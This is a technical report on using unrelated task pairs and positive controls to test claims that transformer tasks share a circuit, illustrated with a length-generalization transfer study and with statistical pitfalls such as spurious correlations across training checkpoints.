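# Unrelated task pairs as negative controls for claims that tasks share a circuit

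## Background: circuits, shared mechanisms and negative controls

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it examines one task at a time. Researchers pick something a model can do, such as adding two numbers, and look for the small set of internal parts responsible, which they call a circuit. Once they have found circuits for two tasks, they can compare them. If the circuits look alike, the model may solve both tasks in the same way, and this may be why training on one task improves the other.

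This is a shared-mechanism claim, and two circuits can look alike even when the claim is false. One way to check is to repeat the whole analysis on two tasks that should have no relevant mechanism in common. This second pair is a negative control, a case where the claimed effect should be absent but the suspected sources of error are present. The two tasks in the claim are the related pair.

### Components and circuits

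A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds something to these vectors. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

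where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors coming out of the previous layer and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors plus the attention output. The running sum is known as the residual stream.

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads. A head moves information between positions by computing, at each position, a set of weights over the tokens so far and adding a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, without moving information between them. Researchers associate MLP blocks with transforming features and recalling facts. In this report, a component is any part that a researcher can switch off or replace by itself, usually one attention head or one MLP block. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) compare in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234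 and 1,188 components.

Because every output goes into the same sum, any component can influence any later one, and the model can be drawn as a graph with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph that an analysis identifies as responsible for the model's behaviour on one task. The standard example is the induction circuit. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries information about B. At the final B, a head in a later layer attends strongly to that position and raises the probability of C. In a small two-layer model without MLP blocks, these two heads and the link between them are sufficient. They are also useful for almost any text with repetition, so two tasks might have heads in common without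 being related in any interesting way.

### How researchers find a circuit

In ablation, the crudest method, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how far performance falls. If accuracy drops from 90% to 40%, the behaviour depends heavily on that component, but a drop to 89% suggests that it hardly matters. The weakness is that a component may never output zero in normal operation, in which case some of the drop comes from later layers receiving unusual input.

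Activation patching avoids this by borrowing a value from another prompt. Take a sentence from the indirect object identification task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The researcher writes a corrupted version with a different right answer, runs the model on both prompts, and then runs the original again with one component's activation taken from the corrupted run. The importance of a set of components $S$ on the input $x$ is

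$$s_S(x) = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{original run with } S \text{ replaced})$$

where $M$ is a measure of performance, often the logit difference, i.e. the gap between the scores that the model assigns to the right and the wrong answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Swapping in a random name tests something different from swapping the two names already in the sentence.

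Patching takes a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which $M$ changes as an activation $h$ changes:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Suppose an activation is a single number that is 2 units lower in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.5. The estimated loss of performance is then 2 × 0.5 = 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every component. The estimate relies on the model behaving roughly linearly between the two prompts, so it can miss effects that depend on several components together. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the original and the corrupted input.

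Turning scores into a circuit requires a cut-off. In their main analysis, Li and Subramani keep the top-scoring 10% of components on each example and define the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. A different cut-off would give a different circuit, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

### Overlap and faithfulness

The usual measure of similarity between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union (IoU), which is what "overlap" means here unless a study counts differently:

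$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. If one circuit has 8 components, the other has 6, and 4 appear in both, then 10 appear in either and the overlap is 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared components to 1 for identical circuits.

Faithfulness concerns a single circuit, and measures how much of the model's performance survives when only the circuit is left working. Mueller and colleagues define it as

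$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(N)$ is the performance of the full model, $m(C)$ the performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the performance with every component ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 5, the circuit alone 4 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The ratio has no fixed bounds. It exceeds 1 when the circuit does better alone than inside the full model, as can happen when the ablated parts were working against the right answer, and it becomes erratic when the denominator is close to zero.

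A circuit can get a high score whether its parts matter mainly for this task or the model uses them for nearly everything. Specificity is the degree to which a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. Researchers have to measure it separately, by ablating the circuit and testing the model on different tasks.

### From two circuits to a shared mechanism

The usual argument for a shared mechanism goes as follows.

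1. Find a circuit for each of the two tasks.
2. Measure how similar the circuits are, either by their overlap or by comparing how much each component's ablation harms each task.
3. Relate the similarity to the model's behaviour. For instance, examine many checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) and see whether the circuits are more alike at the checkpoints where skill transfers from one task to the other.
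4. Infer that the model performs the same computation on both tasks.

Studies differ in how many of these steps they take. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) relies on overlap (78% of the attention heads in its two circuits) and a close reading of what the heads do, but has no comparison across checkpoints. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares, across checkpoints, similarity in the use of attention heads with the transfer of an ability to handle long inputs.

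Step 4 is the weakest step in the argument, because two tasks can share a component without sharing a computation. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so a single attention head can serve two tasks through unrelated features. Both circuits will then contain that head, even though the model uses it differently for each task.

A study can also get through steps 1 to 3 without a shared mechanism in less subtle ways. Some components may be necessary for any task. For example, one attention head that Li and Subramani found in all six of their circuits for Llama-3.2-3B attends mostly to the marker that opens the text. The tasks may also share only their format. Two tasks in *MIB*, one about the colour of an object described in the prompt and one about school science, both require the model to choose a letter from A to D. Similarity and transfer may correlate simply because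 both rise over training, when most things change. General ability can have the same effect when a study compares different models or training runs, if the more capable ones transfer better and also happen to have more similar circuits.

Finally, the similarity may come from the method. Li and Subramani extracted circuits with two attribution methods, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. One of these methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. In this comparison, the choice of method affected overlap more than the choice of task did.

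Under some of these rival explanations, the two tasks do share something, such as components that every task needs. Li and Subramani suggest that such general-purpose reuse may help models generalize. But because all the other tasks use these components too, they cannot explain why transfer happens between these two in particular.

### The logic of a negative control

Laboratory scientists routinely deal with this kind of problem. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe an experimental control as a set of conditions that encodes an assumption from prior knowledge, so that a departure from the assumption exposes a fault. In one example, from political science, researchers encouraged some people to vote in a 1998 election and wanted to know whether this made them more likely to vote in 1999. They also compared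 the groups' turnout in 1996. Encouragement in 1998 cannot have affected an election two years earlier, so a difference in 1996 would have meant that the encouraged group contained more habitual voters from the start. The researchers found no substantial difference, which made the habitual-voter explanation much less plausible.

A control pair works in the same way. If a rival explanation is enough to produce the pattern in the related pair, and it also operates in the control pair, then the control pair should show the same pattern. If it does not, either the rival explanation is not enough to produce the pattern or it does not operate in the control pair. The result therefore weakens the rival explanation only if the researcher has good grounds for thinking that it operates in the control pair.

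In terms of probability, a pattern $E$ favours the shared-mechanism claim $S$ over a rival $R$ by the factor

$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

where $R$ means that the rival operates and there is no shared mechanism. Without a control, the denominator is a guess. A control pair in which the rival operates gives some evidence about it, although a single pair is a single observation.

A control pair can test a rival explanation only if that explanation also applies to the pair, which is easy to overlook. For example, a researcher might find high overlap between the two multiple-choice tasks in *MIB* and propose that the model retrieves the relevant fact in the same way for both. As a control, she compares addition with indirect object identification and finds low overlap. This counts against the idea that the attribution method returns much the same components for every task, since she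 used the same method on both pairs. It doesn't test whether the shared answer format explains the overlap, because neither control task involves answer letters. To test that, she would need a control that keeps the letters but changes how the model must choose among them, such as pairing the science questions with a task that asks only for the longest option.

Epidemiologists impose the same condition when they use negative controls to detect hidden causes in observational data. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* lists the assumption that the same confounding affects the control and the relation of interest. It also recommends that researchers define the sources and expected direction of bias in advance. Naming rival explanations beforehand matters for circuit studies too, because researchers can always find a reason afterwards to say that an inconvenient control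 pair was somewhat related.

Even a well-chosen control can mislead. According to *Negative controls*, a methods paper on the epidemiological technique, a null result can come from two biases that cancel, and the main result can be unbiased even when the control is biased. So if a control pair has high overlap, the related tasks may still share a mechanism, but their overlap is no longer good evidence for it.

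### Why a positive control is needed as well

Failing to find a pattern is informative only if the method could have detected one. Hunter and colleagues describe a drug screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. Untreated samples showed whether the film grew at all. Samples treated with an antibiotic already known to block the film completely showed whether the test could detect a compound that worked. Without the antibiotic samples, a screen that found no working compounds could have meant either that the compounds were ineffective or that the test was faulty.

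Finding a relationship in the related pair does not show that the method could detect one in the control pair, because the control pair involves at least one other task and the measurement may be weaker on it. The model may be poor at that task, or the scores may vary too little to correlate with anything. Ablation can also have no effect. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, removing the circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. A comparison based on such a circuit would show no relationship to other tasks whether or not one existed.

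A positive control is a case where sharing is known or nearly certain. One simple version splits the examples of a single task in half and treats the halves as two tasks. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit, which makes it possible to check directly whether a method recovers the right connections. Some studies contain unlabeled positive controls. In Li and Subramani's data, neuron-level circuits have almost no overlap for nearly every pair of tasks. The exception is the easy and the challenging halves of one science benchmark, where overlap is expected. This exception makes the near-zero values elsewhere easier to believe.

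### Two meanings of "control task"

"Control task" has two senses in this literature. Cai and colleagues use it for a real task unrelated to the one they are studying. The older sense, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is a task with random labels, which tests whether a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations) is learning the labels by itself. A network may well have a mechanism for copying a number, but it has none for labels drawn at random after its training, so the two controls test for different errors. This report uses "control pair" for unrelated real tasks and "random-label control task" for Hewitt and Liang's version.

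## A control pair in use: the length-generalization study

Transformers often lack length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in their training data. For example, a small model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can still get 20-digit sums wrong, although the longer sums need only more of the same steps. Cai and colleagues found that a model can gain this ability on one task by training on a related task with longer inputs, and called this length generalization transfer. They also found signs that the two tasks use the same attention heads. They used unrelated tasks as controls twice, once to check what causes the transfer and once to check whether the similarity in head use is related to it.

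### The tasks and the training

Every experiment combines a main task, which the model practises only on short inputs, with one or two auxiliary tasks, which it practises on inputs up to twice as long. In the arithmetic experiments the main task is reverse add, the addition of two numbers written with their last digit first. Writing them this way lets the model produce the answer in the order in which the carries arise. The input 82050465+23782955=, for example, stands for 56,405,028 + 55,928,732. The answer is 112,333,760, which the model should write as 067333211. Here are four tasks applied to this one input:

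| Task | Correct output | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| reverse add | 067333211 | add the two numbers |
| no carry | 057323100 | add each pair of digits separately and keep only the last digit of each result |
| carry only | 010010111 | write 1 wherever a carry arrives from the previous pair, and 0 elsewhere |
| copy-first-op | 82050465 | repeat the first number |

The first three outputs are Cai and colleagues' examples, and the fourth follows from their description of the task. In the second position, the no-carry digit is 2 + 3 = 5, but the first pair, 8 + 2, produces a carry, so the true digit is 6. Adding the no-carry and carry-only outputs position by position gives the reverse-add output exactly. (If a 9 receives a carry, the model should write 0, and the carry-only output already includes the carry into the next position.) The two auxiliary tasks therefore cover nearly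 everything addition requires, apart from combining their results. Copy-first-op has the same input format but involves no arithmetic, and the model doesn't need the second number.

The study covers five other combinations of related tasks. It also pairs reverse add with reverse subtract, and with multiplication by a three-digit number in which the model writes out the intermediate steps. For strings, one main task is copying, with multi-query associative recall (MQAR) as its auxiliary task. In MQAR, the model receives fragments of a string and supplies the character that follows each one. The other main string task is capitalize-reverse, which reverses a string and switches upper and lower case, and each of these operations is a separate auxiliary task. The last group uses mazes, for which the model either writes out a depth-first search, including the dead ends, or gives only the shortest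 path.

In most of the arithmetic and string groups, training inputs have up to 16 digits or characters for the main task and up to 32 for the auxiliary tasks. In the multiplication group, the limits are 8 and 16 digits. For mazes, length means the number of connected squares, and the limits are 32 and 64. The grid is always 8 by 8, because a larger one would include squares whose names the model had never encountered.

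The models that Cai and colleagues trained from scratch have six layers with six attention heads each. Each training step uses one of the group's tasks, chosen at random, with lengths drawn from that task's range. Arithmetic training runs for 20,000 steps and string training for 5,000. The test has 1,024 examples, and an answer counts as correct only if every character is right. Each configuration has five runs, with different random initial weights but the same data.

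### How far the ability transfers

Models trained on reverse add alone fail beyond 16 digits. Models also trained on a related auxiliary task with up to 32 digits can often add numbers about that long. In the group with no carry and carry only, accuracy stays low above 32 digits, where no task had training examples, so the model does not learn to add numbers of arbitrary length.

The string and maze groups follow the same pattern. In the mazes, longer problems in either shortest path or depth-first search help with the other task.

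Awasthi (2025), in *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks*, also found that training on suitable auxiliary tasks helps with longer inputs in sorting and reversal. Hu (2025), in *Beyond Single-Task*, trained much larger language models on many tasks, then fine-tuned them on addition with one to five digits. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy on 30-digit addition. These accuracy results make it more credible that tasks can help each other in this way, but they don't show what happens inside the model.

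To measure transfer, Cai and colleagues use the generalization gap, which is the average difference in accuracy between the main and the auxiliary task over a range of input lengths, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A formula that fits this description is

$$G = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \left|\,a_{\text{aux}}(\ell) - a_{\text{main}}(\ell)\,\right|$$

where $L$ is the set of test lengths and $a(\ell)$ is the accuracy at length $\ell$, written as a fraction. Suppose a researcher tests at lengths 8, 16, 24 and 32. The model is perfect on the auxiliary task throughout, while its accuracy on the main task is 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The differences are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.9, so the gap is 1.4/4 = 0.35. A gap of 0 means that the two accuracy curves coincide. They also coincide when the model fails at both tasks, so a small gap is a sign of transfer only if the model does well on the auxiliary task.

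With this measure, Cai and colleagues varied the training lengths of reverse add and of its two auxiliary tasks, no carry and carry only, between 4 and 256. Transfer was strongest when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length. The lengths in the main experiments, 16 and 32, are at the edge of this range. They offer the intuition that with a larger difference the model overfits to the difference itself, learning that one task comes with short inputs and the other with long ones.

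Even at favourable lengths, transfer succeeds in only some of the five runs. Because the runs use the same data, Cai and colleagues attribute the variation entirely to the initial weights. Accuracy also varies within a single run. When reverse add is trained with no carry and carry only, accuracy on sums of up to 16 digits rises quickly and stays high, but between 17 and 32 digits it fluctuates considerably during training. Strict scoring may explain part of this. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get only about 72% of 33-digit answers entirely right, so small changes in per-digit accuracy can produce large changes in the score. The fluctuations are useful for the later analysis because they provide checkpoints with different amounts of transfer.

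Transfer also depends on how the model represents position. The main experiments use rotary positional encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention heads compare, each by an angle that depends on its position in the text. When Cai and colleagues removed this encoding but kept the rest of the architecture the same, transfer became clearly weaker in most groups. A plausible rival explanation is therefore that the model only needs practice with later positions, which any long task would provide.

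### The behavioural control

Training a model on 32-digit subtraction gives it practice with long inputs and long answers as well as with subtraction. To separate these effects, Cai and colleagues replaced the related auxiliary task with an unrelated one that takes the same kind of input. They paired reverse add with copy-first-op, and string copy with string reversal. If practice with long inputs were enough, the main task should have improved in both pairs. It improved in neither, and they concluded that the relation between the tasks is crucial. The maze tasks had no corresponding control.

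For reverse add, this is fairly direct evidence against the idea that any long task in the addition format would have the same effect. It doesn't show which property of the related tasks matters, or whether copy-first-op resembles them closely enough in other respects.

How much a failed control shows depends on how much results vary between runs. Suppose a related auxiliary task produces transfer in three of five runs. If copy-first-op were equally helpful, five failures in a row would have probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if the related task succeeds in only one of five runs, that probability rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the failures could easily be bad luck. These success rates are invented, but they show why the number of successful runs matters as much as the best run, which Cai and colleagues print in bold in their plots.

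In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues varied how closely the tasks were related by removing one auxiliary task at a time from the two groups that had two. Transfer weakened every time. For reverse add, the no-carry task alone helped more than the carry-only task alone, and for capitalize-reverse, reversal alone helped more than capitalization alone. The researchers describe the more helpful task in each case as the more relevant one.

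The training procedure picks tasks with equal probability, so a group with two auxiliary tasks spends two thirds of its training on them and a group with one spends half. Removing an auxiliary task therefore changes the amount of practice on long inputs as well as its content. Comparing single auxiliary tasks avoids this problem, but it isn't obvious in advance which of them is more relevant. One could argue that carry only should be closer to addition, since carrying is the part of addition that connects one digit to the next. The results can't confirm a relevance ranking that was derived from them.

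Cai and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with SmolLM-360M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text and code. They fine-tuned it for 2,500 steps on arithmetic tasks or 1,000 on string tasks. Reverse add again benefited from reverse subtract, and from no carry and carry only together, but not from copy-first-op. The failure of copy-first-op is more informative here because the pretrained model was already good at extending copying tasks to longer inputs. It could handle the long auxiliary inputs, but this ability did not carry over to addition. Capitalize-reverse also benefited from its two auxiliary tasks, though part of that result may reflect what the model could do before fine-tuning.

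Another result from SmolLM is harder to reconcile with the idea that only closely related tasks help. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of its pretraining, between steps 160,000 and 2.56 million, on reverse add and on shortest paths. The later the checkpoint, the better the fine-tuned model handled longer inputs. Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to zero on reverse add, and the names for the maze squares were new to it. Pretraining on ordinary text and code therefore helped even though they look nothing like these tasks. They may contain many smaller operations that the tasks need, such as finding an earlier item and copying it. In that case, whether two tasks count as related depends on the operations they involve, which may not be clear from a description of the tasks.

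### Two ways to compare attention heads

The behavioural control addresses the cause of transfer, but it cannot show that the model uses the same internal parts for both tasks. To investigate that, Cai and colleagues compared the small models' attention heads at different checkpoints using two measures, both of which are higher when the tasks differ more.

The first measure is the attention matrix difference. A head's attention weights on a sequence form a matrix, with one row for every position that is collecting information and one column for every position it can collect from. Each row adds up to 1. To compare two tasks, the researcher takes the matrices of the same head on each task, subtracts one from the other entry by entry, drops the minus signs and adds everything up, over all heads. For head $h$, with matrices $P^h$ on one task and $Q^h$ on the other, this gives

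$$D_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i,j}\left|P^{h}_{ij} - Q^{h}_{ij}\right|$$

If one row is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) on the first task and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) on the second, it contributes 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the total. A row can contribute at most 2, when the head attends to completely different positions on the two tasks. Because the measure is a sum, longer sequences can produce larger values, which makes it hard to compare groups with different input lengths. It also counts every head equally, even those that neither task needs.

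The second measure is the difference between ablation maps, and it takes more steps.

1. Take one attention head and replace its output with its average over a batch of examples.
2. Record how far the model's accuracy falls on the main task.
3. Repeat this for all 36 heads and arrange the results in a 6 by 6 grid, the task's ablation map.
4. Make a second map for the auxiliary task.
5. Subtract one map from the other, drop the minus signs and take the average.

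Cai and colleagues call this activation patching, but in the terms used here it is mean ablation. If $A$ and $B$ are the two maps, the measure is

$$D_{\text{abl}} = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\left|A_{ij} - B_{ij}\right|$$

A model with only two layers of two heads makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose that the maps for addition, subtraction and copying are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.60 & 0.05\\ 0.10 & 0.40\end{pmatrix}\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}0.50 & 0.05\\ 0.00 & 0.60\end{pmatrix}\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}0.00 & 0.70\\ 0.10 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

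The 0.60 in the corner of $A$ means that addition loses 60 percentage points of accuracy without that head. The four differences between addition and subtraction are 0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.10. Those between addition and copying are 0.60, 0.65, 0 and 0.35, which average 0.40. Addition and subtraction rely mostly on the same two heads, while copying relies on a different one.

Unlike measuring the overlap between circuits, this procedure needs no cut-off to decide which heads belong to a circuit, so a head that matters slightly more for one task than for the other changes the result only slightly. But an ablation cannot remove more accuracy than the model had. If accuracy on one task is 0.2, no entry in that task's map can exceed 0.2, so the maps reflect both which heads the model uses and how well it performs each task.

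Both measures leave out the MLP blocks. A head can bring two digits together, but the model may well add them in an MLP block afterwards, and the measures would be the same whether or not the two tasks shared that step.

### What the comparison found

Cai and colleagues checked whether each measure tracks the generalization gap across checkpoints. If transfer comes from shared heads, each measure should track the gap in the related pairs but not in the control pair. Their results for each reported combination are below.

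| Tasks | Does transfer occur? | Does the attention difference follow the gap? | Does the ablation-map difference follow the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse add, no carry | yes | yes | yes |
| reverse add, reverse subtract | yes | yes | yes |
| capitalize-reverse, capitalize, reverse | yes | no | yes |
| string copy, MQAR | yes | no | yes |
| string copy, string reverse | no | no | yes, according to the joint description of the string tasks |
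| reverse add, copy-first-op | no | no | no |

The arithmetic results are the clearest. Reverse add and reverse subtract are also the pair most expected to share a circuit on independent grounds because, as Cai and colleagues note, Quirke and colleagues had already identified circuits for parts of reverse addition and shown that they transfer to subtraction. This makes the pair close to a positive control, although Cai's team did not present it as one. For reverse add and copy-first-op, neither measure correlates with the gap. If the gap in this pair varied enough for a correlation to be visible, this is evidence against general changes during training as the explanation for the results in the other arithmetic pairs.

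With strings, the two measures disagree, probably because attention matrices record which positions a head attends to, and related string tasks may require the same head to attend to different positions. For example, the model needs the third character of the input to write the third character of a copy, but the third from the end to write the third character of a reversed string. A head that fetches characters for both tasks would do the same job in each but produce very different matrices. Cai and colleagues similarly suggest that the use of heads reflects functional similarity better than attention weights do. This is plausible, but they infer it from the fact that ablation maps correlate with the gap and attention matrices do not. If a measure is preferred because it correlates with transfer, that correlation is no longer independent evidence that transfer comes from shared heads.

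The preprint describes these relations in words and plots. Its text and captions give no correlation coefficients, significance tests or number of checkpoints used for the correlations. The example maps for reverse add and reverse subtract come from four checkpoints, at steps 2,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000. Without coefficients, it is hard to tell whether the control pair differs sharply from the related pairs or only shows a weaker version of the same trend. In the abstract of the conference version, Cai and colleagues appropriately claim only "initial mechanistic evidence" that transfer correlates with the reuse of attention heads. In the appendix they call the control a sanity check, but also treat it as further support that the patterns are "not incidental".

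Cai and colleagues label only one pair in the circuit analysis as a control, reverse add and copy-first-op. String copy and string reverse served as a control in the behavioural experiment, where no transfer occurred. In the circuit analysis, they list this pair among the ordinary string tasks and report that, for these tasks as a group, the ablation maps become more similar as the gap shrinks. If that holds for copy and reverse, a pair without transfer shows the same relation that they use elsewhere as evidence of shared mechanisms, and the second control would then contradict the first. But the description may fit the other two string groups and only loosely fit this one. A separate coefficient for each pair would distinguish these possibilities.

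## Why circuit similarity and behaviour can correlate without a shared mechanism

Cai and colleagues support their claim about shared attention heads with a correlation across checkpoints. Other studies calculate this kind of correlation across models, or across the individual problems in a test. In each case, a different factor could produce the correlation without a shared mechanism. Checkpoints differ in how long the model has trained, models differ in general ability, and problems differ in difficulty. Each of these factors can affect both the circuits and the behaviour.

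### Slow trends correlate by accident

Yule (1926) gave the classic demonstration in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* He compared the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911, and found a correlation of 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one, yet Yule thought it absurd to think that either quantity affected the other, even indirectly. Both had fallen for decades. The usual test assumes that one year's value doesn't help predict the next year's, which was plainly false here.

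Yule illustrated how badly the test can fail with two regular waves, one a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, however, both waves look like nearly straight lines, so their correlation is close to 1 or −1. If the stretch falls at a random point in the cycle, these extremes are the most likely results and values near zero are the least likely.

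During training, accuracy can rise on most tasks while the attention heads settle into stable roles. The generalization gap and the difference in head use may therefore both fall because the model is still learning. Even two quantities with no common cause can drift in the same direction over a few thousand steps.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and independently generated a behaviour. An ordinary regression test found a significant relationship between the neurons and the behaviour in all 1,000 simulations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer used real recordings and found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

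### How many observations 20 checkpoints are worth

The problem is worse when each value in a series closely resembles the one before it. The correlation between successive values is the series' autocorrelation. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, cite a formula from 1935, due to the statistician Bartlett, for the effective sample size. This is the number of independent observations that would give as reliable a correlation as the $n$ dependent ones:

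$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the autocorrelations of the two series. Suppose a researcher has 20 checkpoints and both autocorrelations are 0.9. Then $ab$ is 0.81, and the effective sample size is 20 × 0.19/1.81, or about 2. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a high correlation in such data means almost nothing. If both autocorrelations were 0.5, the same 20 checkpoints would be worth 12 independent observations.

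Saving checkpoints more often barely changes the effective sample size. With twice as many checkpoints from the same run, each one is more similar to the one before it, and under the formula's assumptions the autocorrelations rise from 0.9 to about 0.95. The effective sample size is then 40 × 0.1/1.9, which is still about 2.

The formula is also too optimistic for most training runs, because it assumes that each value depends only on the previous one plus noise and that neither series has a lasting trend. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) reports that Yule's simulations suggested that, for some series without a stable average, the measured correlation never settles on a fixed value, even when the series are independent. For such series, a longer training run would not make a spurious correlation less likely.

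Accuracy fluctuates in the length-generalization study, which may make its autocorrelation lower than that of a smooth learning curve. If head similarity rises and falls with accuracy, that is better evidence than a shared downward slope. Cai and colleagues could calculate the autocorrelations from the data behind their plots.

### Taking training time out of the correlation

One remedy is differencing, or correlating the changes between checkpoints instead of the values themselves. A steady trend adds the same amount to every change, so it doesn't affect the correlation. If the gap at four checkpoints is 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the changes are −0.1, −0.3 and 0, and the researcher checks whether head use also became more similar mainly between the second and third checkpoints.

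Differencing isn't reliable by itself. Harris tried a related correction, predicting each value from the previous one and analysing only what was left over. It still gave too many false positives, because his signals didn't follow this simple model and some of the slow drift remained. Training curves can also jump when a model suddenly learns a skill. If two tasks improve at the same moment for unrelated reasons, differencing leaves that coincidence in the data.

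A cleaner comparison takes one checkpoint from each of several runs, all at the same training step. This holds training time constant, and the checkpoints are independent observations because each run starts from different random weights. The comparison needs many runs, though. With the five that Cai and colleagues trained for each configuration, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 30 it only has to exceed 0.36. Training 30 is practical because their models are small. A run took at most two hours on a machine with two consumer graphics cards, so 30 would take at most 60 hours.

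A researcher who wants to use all the checkpoints can instead swap series between runs. Harris calls the equivalent method for brain recordings session permutation. For training runs, it would work like this:

1. In each run, calculate the correlation between the gap and the difference in head use across checkpoints, and add up the results over all runs.
2. Pair the gap from each run with the head-use series from a randomly chosen run, matching the training steps, and calculate the total again.
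3. Repeat this for every possible way of pairing the runs.
4. Count how many of these pairings give a total at least as high as the true one.

Swapping runs removes any relationship specific to each run but keeps correlations that come only from the stages of training, because every run goes through the same stages. Harris puts the minimum at five sessions, which allow 120 pairings and a smallest possible p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008, so five runs per configuration would be just enough.

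Afyouni and colleagues used real brain scans to show the value of swapping. They correlated activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. The swapped data act as a negative control because they keep the slow fluctuations of the original data, but the two brains can't be connected. About six correlations should have been significant by chance, but 40 were significant without a correction for autocorrelation, and only three with the correction they developed.

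Swapping doesn't rule out causes that vary from run to run. A run with favourable initial weights might learn both tasks well and also develop tidier attention heads, even if the heads don't cause transfer. Harris thinks his most reliable method is to have the experimenter generate one of the two series at random. Researchers can't assign head similarity at random, but they could randomly assign runs to a training change meant to increase it and see whether transfer improves.

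### When accuracy affects both measures

None of these remedies addresses the fact that the ablation maps in the length-generalization study depend directly on the accuracy they are meant to explain, because a model can't lose more accuracy than it had.

Suppose two tasks use exactly the same heads in a model with only four. Removing the first head destroys 80% of whatever accuracy the model has, removing the second destroys 40%, and removing either of the others has no effect. If the model is always perfect on the auxiliary task, that task's ablation map is (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0). Here is what happens as accuracy on the main task falls:

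| Main-task accuracy | Generalization gap | Main-task ablation map | Average difference between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | (0.80, 0.40, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.48, 0.24, 0, 0) | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.16, 0.08, 0, 0) | 0.24 |

The gap and the map difference correlate perfectly, although the two tasks rely on the same heads in the same proportions throughout. How much this affects the real results depends on the length of the inputs used for the ablations, which Cai and colleagues don't give in their description of the measure. The effect would be small on short inputs, where accuracy quickly becomes high and stable, but it could be large on inputs of 17 to 32 digits. Dividing each map by the model's accuracy on that task would remove most of the effect, except when accuracy is close to zero.

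The other measure, the difference between attention matrices, doesn't involve accuracy. It also tracks the gap in the related arithmetic pairs, so the accuracy effect can't explain all of the arithmetic evidence. For the string tasks, only the ablation maps track the gap, and the accuracy effect could produce that pattern. It could also explain why the description of the string results seems to include copying and reversal, a pair that shows no transfer.

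### Why a control pair may show no correlation

Two quantities can correlate only if both vary. Transfer should fail in a control pair, and if it fails equally at every checkpoint, the generalization gap hardly changes. The measured correlation will then be weak however much the heads change.

The standard formula for range restriction shows how large this effect can be. If the correlation is $r$ in data with a wide spread, and the spread of one variable shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its former size, the expected correlation is

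$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

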